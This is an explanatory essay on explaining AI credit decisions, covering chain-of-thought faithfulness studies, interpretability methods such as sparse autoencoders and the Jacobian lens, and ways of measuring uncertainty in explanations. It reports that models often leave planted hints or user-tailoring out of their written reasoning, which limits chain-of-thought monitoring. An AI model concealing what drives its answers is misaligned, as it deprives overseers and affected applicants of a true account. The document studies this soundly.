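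The hint that gave a professor's opinion had the highest rate of acknowledgement under the keyword search and the second lowest when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. The keyword search accepted any chain of thought that used a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought that mentioned the professor but argued for the same answer on other grounds could therefore pass the keyword search and fail Claude Sonnet 4's check.

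An officer who saw only the final answer would miss most disclosures of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned it, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the models may have omitted the hint because final answers are usually short summaries and nobody had asked for a list of influences.

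Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, used hints closer to what a model might encounter in practice. They asked 15 openly available models for advice on subjects such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and included evidence of the user's political or ethical views. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool, such as an email search. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material from which the model had to infer them. The team checked whether the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer to those views.

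All 15 models recorded this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the user's views. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the tool and the user's message for only seven of them. In at least one of those seven, the gap narrowed mostly because the model recorded the decision less often when the evidence was in the user's message.

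The bank's model would probably read the applicant's file through a tool. If the file contained a hostile note from a previous loan officer, the note might affect the recommendation without appearing in the chain of thought. Gema and colleagues tested users' preferences rather than credit files, but their results are a reason for the bank to test for this before relying on the chain of thought.

### What the hint experiment can and cannot show

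If a planted hint, such as a professor's opinion, often changes a model's answer but the model's written reasoning leaves it out, the reasoning is incomplete. This evidence is strong because the researchers control the hint and know it was the only deliberate change. The stated reasons may still have influenced the answer, though, since a model might use both the professor's opinion and a scientific argument but write down only the argument.

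Some answers also change by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers to identical prompts, so one run is weak evidence about faithfulness. Suppose a hint appears to change 20% of answers, but 2% would have switched to the suggested answer anyway. Then the hint did not cause about one in ten of the changes, and a model that always disclosed real influences could score only 90%. Researchers can estimate this error by running the original question several times.

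A high score for mentioning planted hints gives little assurance that a model will disclose influences nobody planted, such as a postcode or a foreign name. Results for one kind of hint may also not apply to another. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

The hint experiment also does not test whether the chain of thought affects the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. They found that how often it changed varied a great deal between tasks. The two tests can give different results. A model that needs its written arithmetic to calculate the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, but omits that a hostile note affected its verdict, will pass Lanham and colleagues' test and fail the hint experiment. As Moshkovitz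 and colleagues observe, researchers have proposed incompatible notions of faithfulness for chains of thought, so anyone who calls a model's reasoning "faithful" needs to specify the test.

Following a hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model can easily leave it out of its chain of thought, but a model that has to plan a long fraud may need to write the plan down. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that chains of thought can be very useful for monitoring even though they don't fully match the computation. This seems right for catching complicated misbehaviour. Chains of thought help the refused applicant much less, because a bias against her postcode could affect the recommendation without any written steps.

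Like language models, people in experiments described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices. A loan officer's explanation of a refusal may therefore be no more faithful than a model's. But the bank can repeatedly rerun the model on altered versions of the file, which it cannot do with an officer who remembers the case.

### Reading the activations

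Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a model's internal computation instead of the text it writes. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate them by describing a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ·Σⱼ|zⱼ|

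where h is the list of activations, each column of D is a feature's direction, and zⱼ is how strongly feature j is present. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many or strong features, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. Researchers then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give the feature a name, such as "late payments". The name is a hypothesis about what the feature represents.

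The same activations can fit more than one description. Suppose a model has two activations, and the dictionary contains "late payments" in direction (1, 0), "debt" in direction (0, 1) and "financial trouble" in direction (0.6, 0.8). Our applicant's activations are (5, 4), which could be 5 of "late payments" plus 4 of "debt", or 2 of "late payments" plus 5 of "financial trouble". Both descriptions are exact and use two features. The formula above selects the second because its strengths add up to 7 instead of 9. A common alternative limits only the number of features, and with a limit of two it ranks both descriptions equally. Neither rule shows whether the model treats debt as a separate concept.

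This is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether the data are enough to single out one correct description. Barez and colleagues explain that it arises when features have similar directions, which is probably unavoidable in large language models. They report that when researchers train the same kind of autoencoder on the same data with different random seeds, often fewer than half of the features match. Common, clear features are more stable than rare ones. Researchers must also choose how sparse to make the description and which type of autoencoder to use. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that nobody has formally connected these choices to what the features mean.

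Even a feature that looks sensible can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that did not activate on "short" because a more specific feature for that word activated instead. Similarly, a "debt" feature might not activate for an applicant with student loans because a "student loan" feature does. An auditor who checked only the "debt" feature would wrongly conclude that debt played no part in the refusal.

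Researchers who want to know how features combine to produce an answer look for a *circuit*, the set of internal parts that carries out a particular computation. Several circuits may fit the same behaviour. If a model has two routes that can each lead to a refusal, an analyst might find one and stop looking. Barez and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who showed that a complex enough matching method can fit a proposed algorithm to almost any network, even one with random weights. A good fit is therefore convincing only if the method is simple enough that it could have failed.

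Some circuit analyses study a replacement for the model instead of the model itself. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with sparse features. The replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To make it match exactly on a given prompt, they had to copy some of the original's internal values and add corrections for the remaining errors. Those corrections are parts of the computation that the circuit does not explain.

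Simpler methods sometimes work better. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders did worse than simpler baselines at steering a model's behaviour. In 2026, Karvonen and colleagues found that AI agents with tools for reading a model's activations predicted its behaviour in altered situations no better than agents that read only its transcripts. The internal descriptions added little for these tasks, though these results don't show that they were false.

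Internal analysis has also had successes. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues developed the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates how a small change in a given layer's activations would alter the model's later output, averaged over many prompts. It then lists the words that the current activations make more likely. For example, a model asked for the currency of the country whose capital is Lima may need to work out "Peru" before answering "sol". The lens could reveal that step even if "Peru" never appears in the answer. Barez and colleagues report that the lens has been useful for studying planning and multi-step reasoning.

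Researchers can also use the lens to push a model towards or away from a concept and check whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. This gives them more evidence than whether a reading of the activations seems plausible. But the lens works one token at a time, so "photo" might stand for photography or be the start of "photoperiodism". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens was informative only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Because it uses an average over many prompts, it may also be inaccurate for an unusual one.

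Other internal methods have helped to detect or change behaviour without explaining the whole model. According to Barez and colleagues, Arditi and colleagues controlled whether models refused requests by intervening on their internals. Wang and colleagues found features that could sometimes reveal broad misalignment, in which a model starts to behave badly across many tasks, before behavioural tests did. Such a warning can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, because developers can check it before they release the model.

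### Testing a stated reason

Barez and colleagues recommend treating a model's self-explanation as a hypothesis and testing it by intervening. A researcher with access to the model's activations could remove the "late payments" feature and see whether the recommendation changes. A bank that rents a language model from another company may not have that access, but it can still edit the late payments in the applicant's file and see whether the recommendation changes.

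Suppose the model recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs on the applicant's original file, 17 of 20 when the bank removes the late payments, and 5 of 20 when the bank changes only the postcode. The bank should then doubt the explanation about late payments, however convincing it sounds, and investigate the postcode.

The test could still mislead the officer if she removed only the late payments. If late payments and a high debt-to-income ratio were each enough for a refusal, removing either one alone would not change the decision, even though both were real reasons. She would have to remove both to see their effect.

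## Can the uncertainty of an explanation be measured and disclosed?

Pollsters publish a margin of error with each result, and a bank could do the same for each number in an explanation. It would first have to choose which error to measure, because each of the main methods measures only part of the uncertainty in an explanation.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Which uncertainty it covers |
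|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian LIME and SHAP | The model's scores for altered records | A range for each attribution | Error from limited sampling |
| Calibrated explanations | Scores and true outcomes for held-back cases | Corrected probabilities and attributions, with ranges | Doubt about the prediction |
| Conformal methods | Errors on past cases | A range or set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate | Whichever error the analyst recorded |
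| Withholding | An uncertainty estimate for each prediction | An explanation or none | Epistemic uncertainty |

### Bayesian LIME and SHAP

LIME fits a linear regression to the model's scores for altered records, so an analyst can put error bars on its slopes. In 2021, Slack and colleagues proposed expressing explanations as distributions instead of single numbers, according to *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). The Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP start from a prior, an assumption about how large each attribution is likely to be, made before anyone queries the model. They update the prior with the model's scores and return a credible interval, a range that contains the attribution with a stated probability if the assumptions hold.

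For a weighted regression like LIME's, the uncertainty of the slopes is

Var(b) = s² (ZᵀWZ + Λ)⁻¹

where Z contains the altered records, W their weights, s the scatter of the model's scores around the fitted line, and Λ the strength of the prior. With n equally weighted records, independent standardised features and a weak prior, each slope has a standard error of about s/√n.

The earlier LIME example used 100 altered records and a scatter of 0.2, which gives a standard error of 0.02. Suppose a run returns a slope of 0.05 for late payments and 0.03 for the debt-to-income ratio. The 95% intervals are about 0.011 to 0.089 and −0.009 to 0.069. The second includes zero, so the loan officer cannot be sure that a higher ratio raises the score. The 95% interval for the difference between the slopes is about −0.035 to 0.075, and the probability that late payments rank first is only about 76%. An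 ordinary LIME chart would put late payments at the top without showing this uncertainty.

To narrow each interval to 0.01 on either side of the slope, the bank needs (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.01)², or about 1,540 altered records. To determine only which slope is larger, it needs about 770, and if the slopes were 0.05 and 0.01, about 190 would be enough. The bank can therefore decide how many altered records to query for each applicant.

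The prior can also narrow an interval without any new evidence. With 100 records and a prior under which slopes are probably within about 0.02 of zero, the estimate for late payments falls from 0.05 to 0.025 and its interval becomes about 30% narrower. A bank that reports such intervals should report the prior too.

Even with 1,540 records and a weak prior, the interval covers only sampling error. In the earlier example, a narrow and a wide neighbourhood gave different slopes for late payments. The bank would get a tiny interval around each slope, but the two intervals would not overlap, and the officer could not tell from them which neighbourhood suited her question.

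The straight line may also describe the network poorly. Taking more samples gives a more precise estimate of the best line, but the scatter around it stays at 0.2, which is large for a score between 0 and 1. If the score rose equally on both sides of the applicant's record, the best line would be flat, and Bayesian LIME would report a slope of zero with a narrow interval. The bank should at least report the scatter next to the interval.

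### Calibrated explanations

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70% of the loan applicants given a 0.70 probability of default do default. Löfström and colleagues introduced calibrated explanations in 2024. The method uses past outcomes to correct a model's probabilities, then explains the corrected ones. The explanations can be attributions or counterfactuals, and they include uncertainty intervals.

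The bank could set aside some past borrowers whose records it did not use to train the network. Suppose 124 of the 200 who scored close to 0.70 defaulted. The applicant's corrected probability is then 0.62, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.69. The bank then changes her four late payments to one, and the network's score falls to 0.48. Suppose 84 of the 200 borrowers who scored close to that defaulted, which gives a corrected probability of 0.42. The late payments therefore account for 0.20 of her corrected probability, with a 95% interval of about 0.10 to 0.30.

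This range is much wider than LIME's because it includes uncertainty about whether the network's scores correspond to real defaults, which LIME leaves out. But the range applies to the corrected score. If the bank still makes decisions with the original score, a person whose score of 0.55 corrects to 0.48 could receive reasons for an approval after the bank had refused her.

The bank also needs to know whether people like the applicant repaid their loans. It has some records from before it began using the network, but it now refuses everyone who scores above 0.50 and never learns whether they would have repaid. Its evidence about high scores therefore gets older every year, unlike its evidence about low scores.

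### Conformal methods and their guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For a loan, the set might be "default", "repay" or both, and a loan officer who sees both knows that the prediction is uncertain. *Explainability and uncertainty* (Salvi, Seoni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on medical AI, suggests using similar sets for explanations. Marx and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2023, to give people a set of possible explanations instead of one.

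The same idea can produce a margin of error for SHAP. Suppose the bank computes the attribution to late payments twice for each of 999 past applicants, once quickly, as it would for a new applicant, and once slowly, with a hundred times as many background records. If the 950th smallest gap between the quick and slow results is 0.03, the bank reports each new applicant's quick attribution as accurate to within 0.03.

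If a new applicant comes from the same population as the other 999, her gap is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is therefore among the smallest 950 with a probability of 95%:

P(|a_quick − a_slow| ≤ q) ≥ 1 − α

where q is the 0.03 and α is the 5% error rate the bank chose. This holds for any network and any distribution of gaps, which is why statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free.

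The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the order in which the applicants arrived carries no information. This assumption fails if the bank starts lending in a new city, or if a recession changes who applies. For predictions of default, it also fails because the bank sees outcomes only for people it lent to.

Even when the assumption holds, the 95% is an average over all applicants. Suppose one applicant in ten is self-employed, and the interval is right for 60% of them and 98.9% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 95%, but a self-employed applicant gets a much less reliable explanation than the bank has promised. The bank could detect this by checking the rate separately for each group it can identify.

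The guarantee also covers only the gap the bank recorded. If slow SHAP measures something other than what the applicant asked about, the interval will reliably contain the wrong quantity. To build an interval for faithfulness, the bank would need past cases in which it already knew what the network had relied on, and for a large network it usually has none.

### Withholding the explanation

When epistemic uncertainty is high, a bank could decide not to show an explanation. Zhu and colleagues argue that an explanation describes the model, which is unreliable where it had little data. They propose withholding the explanation then and telling the user that the model lacks training. When epistemic uncertainty is low, they choose the type of explanation based on aleatoric uncertainty. If aleatoric uncertainty is high, they use counterfactuals, because people with similar records had different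 outcomes and a small change to the input is therefore likely to be enough to flip the prediction. If it is low, they use attributions, because small changes to the input should then leave the explanation much the same.

They tested the choice of form on ten tabular datasets with three ways of estimating uncertainty. With the estimator that worked best, higher aleatoric uncertainty was associated with closer counterfactuals on every dataset, with correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. This partly follows from their method, which uses the nearest training example with a different label as the counterfactual. That example is bound to be close where labels are mixed. SHAP explanations were usually less stable when aleatoric uncertainty was higher, but this relationship was less consistent.

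Their evidence for withholding explanations is more limited. It consists mainly of curves showing how many explanations each threshold would reject, and of individual cases, such as a glass sample unlike any in the training data.

Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, ran a more thorough test of withholding explanations. They trained five kinds of model on four tabular datasets, added noise to the inputs at several strengths, and measured how much the order of features in each explanation changed. For each noise strength, they averaged epistemic uncertainty and explanation stability over up to 100 cases, then correlated the averages. Most correlations were below −0.6. On photographs of tomato leaves, the correlation was −1.0.

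A correlation of −1.0 across seven noise levels means only that average uncertainty rose and average stability fell with each increase in noise. It does not show that, of two applicants, the one with the more uncertain score has the less stable explanation. Mikriukov and colleagues therefore also sorted individual cases into three groups by uncertainty. On all three datasets large enough for this, SHAP explanations were markedly less stable in the most uncertain group than in the other two groups.

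They then took the explanations of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and withheld the more uncertain half. They counted an explanation as stable if its ranking correlated at 0.7 or higher with the ranking for the noise-free input. The first column of percentages below is calculated from the rates they report.

| Dataset | Stable before withholding | Stable among those shown | Stable explanations lost |
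|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 64% | 73.5% | 43% |
| Dry beans | 81% | 99.6% | 39% |
| Rice varieties | 88% | 100% | 43% |

For beans and rice, almost every explanation that remained was stable. For wine, more than a quarter were still unstable, probably because the tasters' scores are subjective and the model is about equally uncertain everywhere. When the team explained a neural network's wine predictions with LIME, withholding half of the explanations slightly lowered average stability, from 0.747 to 0.725. The good results may also overstate how well the method works, because the team mixed ten strengths of noise together and some of what it withheld may simply have been the noisiest copies.

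The team found signs that explanations of less uncertain predictions are also more faithful. When it replaced the features that SHAP ranked highest with typical values, the model's output changed more for cases with low uncertainty. However, those cases may also have had more extreme scores, which had more room to change no matter which features the team replaced. A comparison with randomly chosen features would have helped separate these possibilities.

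Withholding saves computing time as well. If an uncertainty estimate takes m runs of the model, an explanation takes d runs, and the bank withholds a fraction ν of explanations, the cost relative to explaining everything is

q = m/d + (1 − ν)

If the estimate takes 50 runs, LIME takes 5,000 and half of the explanations are withheld, the total is 0.01 + 0.5, or 51%, of the runs needed to use LIME on every case. As an alternative, Mikriukov and colleagues suggest explaining every case, but with a slower and more thorough explanation for the uncertain ones.

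Withholding uncertain explanations would suit a bank better than its applicants. The people with the most uncertain scores are those least like the bank's past borrowers, perhaps recent immigrants or people who have never had a loan. They would get no reasons, even though American lenders are required to give them. If the bank has too few similar borrowers to explain a score reliably, it probably also has too few to justify an automatic refusal, so it should pass the application to a loan officer.

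### What the 2026 survey found

For their survey of March 2026, Löfström and colleagues searched two databases for peer-reviewed papers published up to April 2025. They began with 184 and kept 46 that built a measured uncertainty into the explanation itself. Researchers in these papers used uncertainty in three ways:

- to select or weight explanations, for example by giving less weight to attributions from an uncertain part of a model;
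- to train or constrain explanations, for example by using the model's uncertainty to supervise them during training;
- to explain the uncertainty itself, for example by showing intervals next to the attributions.

Bayesian methods were the most common until 2023. The survey reports a move towards calibration, the focus of 8 of the 28 papers from 2024 onwards. This trend is tentative because four of the 28 papers have "calibrated explanations" in their titles, and two of the survey's authors helped to devise that method, so a single research group may account for much of the change. The survey's totals are also inconsistent, and in one place it counts only seven calibration papers over the whole period.

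More important for the loan officer, it found that most of the papers tested the model or the stability of the explanation without checking whether anyone understood the result. The few that involved people were mostly in healthcare or human-computer interaction and often relied on experts' opinions. Löfström and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled how a user should respond to each kind of uncertainty.

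### What people do with the uncertainty

*Uncertainty in XAI* (2024), a review of the methods and their effects on people, noted a lack of studies that show participants how uncertain an explanation is. Existing experiments address narrower questions.

One question is whether people can detect a model's uncertainty without being told about it. *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions* (Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 659 people identified a handwritten digit and 665 others judged whether a review was good, average or bad, all with the help of a model's prediction. Some also saw similar examples from the training data, a display highlighting the influential parts of the input, or a more explicit list of the reasons. The researchers chose cases in which the model's epistemic uncertainty was high or low, but did not show participants that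 uncertainty. Those who saw an explanation then said whether they thought the model was confident.

Participants judged the model to be confident in about 85% of the cases where its uncertainty was low and in 78% of the cases where it was high. The prediction and explanation together had given them almost no idea of how uncertain the model was.

Some explanations led people to rely on the model at the wrong times. When the model's uncertainty was high, highlighting made the odds of people agreeing with it about five times as high as with no explanation, in both tasks. When its uncertainty was low, highlighting made people less likely to agree. Similar examples were the most persuasive style overall and led to overreliance. On digits that the model had confidently misread, the odds of answering correctly were about one-eighth as high for people who saw examples as for people who saw no explanation.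 But each style had its own small set of digits, with only two for each combination of conditions, so some of these differences may come from the digits rather than the explanations.

These results support telling people about uncertainty directly, but do not show that doing so works. Cau and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people predicting others' incomes switched to the model's answer more often when they could see its confidence scores. That is an improvement only if they switched mainly when the model was right.

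A newer study did show people the uncertainty, and then explained it. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, trained a decoder to rebuild each input from a network's internal summary of it. If the decoder fails, the input is probably unlike the training data. Their estimate of the uncertainty is

σ = Σⱼ ωⱼ · |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|

where xⱼ is the original value of feature j, x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt value, and ωⱼ is the feature's share of the total attribution. Because the estimate is a sum over features, it can be divided among them.

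In one example, a model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. More than half of the uncertainty (0.48 of 0.916) came from the feature "smoker". An oncologist explained that a yes-or-no answer was not enough because doctors need to know how much he smokes. With only a single uncertainty score, she would not have been led to ask about his smoking.

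The team then asked five medical experts to judge nine predictions about blood cells. Three predictions were correct with low uncertainty, three were wrong with high uncertainty, and three were wrong with low uncertainty. The experts first saw each prediction with its uncertainty score, and they agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of the 30 responses concerned wrong predictions with low uncertainty, where the score gave the experts a reason to agree.

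The experts next saw which parts of the image the uncertainty came from. Their confidence tended to rise for the correct predictions and fall for the wrong ones with high uncertainty. For the wrong predictions with low uncertainty, the results were mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong answer because the sources of the model's uncertainty matched their own doubts. Similarly, a loan officer might be worried about an applicant's irregular income and then see a chart showing that the network's uncertainty came from the same thing. She might take the agreement as a sign of good judgement and follow the score.

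This study had five experts and no control group, so it cannot establish how disclosure affects reliance. The experts also had to say whether the explanation had changed their confidence, which may have prompted some to look for a change. A stronger test would randomly assign loan officers to see attributions with or without intervals and count how many wrong scores each group followed.

### Who checks the uncertainty estimate?

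An uncertainty interval may be as wrong as the attribution it accompanies. On radar signal data, Zhu and colleagues' three estimators gave correlations of −0.61, −0.04 and +0.30 between aleatoric uncertainty and the distance to a counterfactual. A developer who chose the third would have concluded that their rule for choosing explanations was backwards. Wang and colleagues compared how well different uncertainty estimates tracked a model's errors. For deep ensembles, which compare several trained networks, the average correlation was 0.18 on lung cancer data and −0.26 on colorectal cancer data, where higher uncertainty tended to go with smaller errors. The correlation also varied widely between runs. Salvi and colleagues warn that uncertainty methods often disagree and that there is no standard way to assess them.

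Some of these estimates, however, are easy to test. The bank can run Bayesian LIME 200 times on one application, with 100 altered records each time, and compare the 95% intervals with the slope from a run with a million altered records. About 190 of the 200 intervals should contain that slope. If only 150 do, the intervals are too narrow and the bank can widen them. It can test calibrated and conformal intervals on held-back cases in the same way.

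This answers the objection for sampling error and, as long as the population of applicants is stable, for predictions, but not for faithfulness. A bank that has checked all its intervals could still be using a surrogate that describes the wrong pattern, and its customers might trust the surrogate more because of the intervals. An interval can be accurately labeled "margin of error from sampling: 0.01" but not "95% confidence in this explanation", because it doesn't measure faithfulness.

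### Does disclosure overload the reader?

A list of four attributions becomes twelve numbers once each has a lower and an upper limit. The apartment experiments gave a reason to worry about the extra numbers, since people who could see a simple model's weights sometimes corrected its mistakes less. Salvi and colleagues say that clinicians can find uncertainty measures hard to interpret and use. But they also say that users tend to see the numbers in explanations as objective and precise, so leaving out the intervals has a drawback too.

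The bank can often act on the uncertainty without printing it. If LIME's top two features are too close to rank, the software can keep sampling until the order is clear. If the order is still unclear when it reaches a set limit, the bank can write in its letter that late payments and the debt-to-income ratio both counted against the applicant, and that it cannot tell which counted more. She can understand this without knowing what a credible interval is. The engineer and the auditor can have the full intervals, which they need to find where the explanations fail.

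For the loan officer, a warning that appears only on doubtful cases, like the one that worked in the apartment experiments, is probably better than an interval on every case. But somebody has to set the threshold for showing it. If the warning appears on half of all applications, officers will learn to ignore it. If the bank sets the threshold to keep its queue moving, officers may never see the warning on the cases that need it. An auditor should therefore be able to see the threshold and count the wrong refusals issued without a warning.
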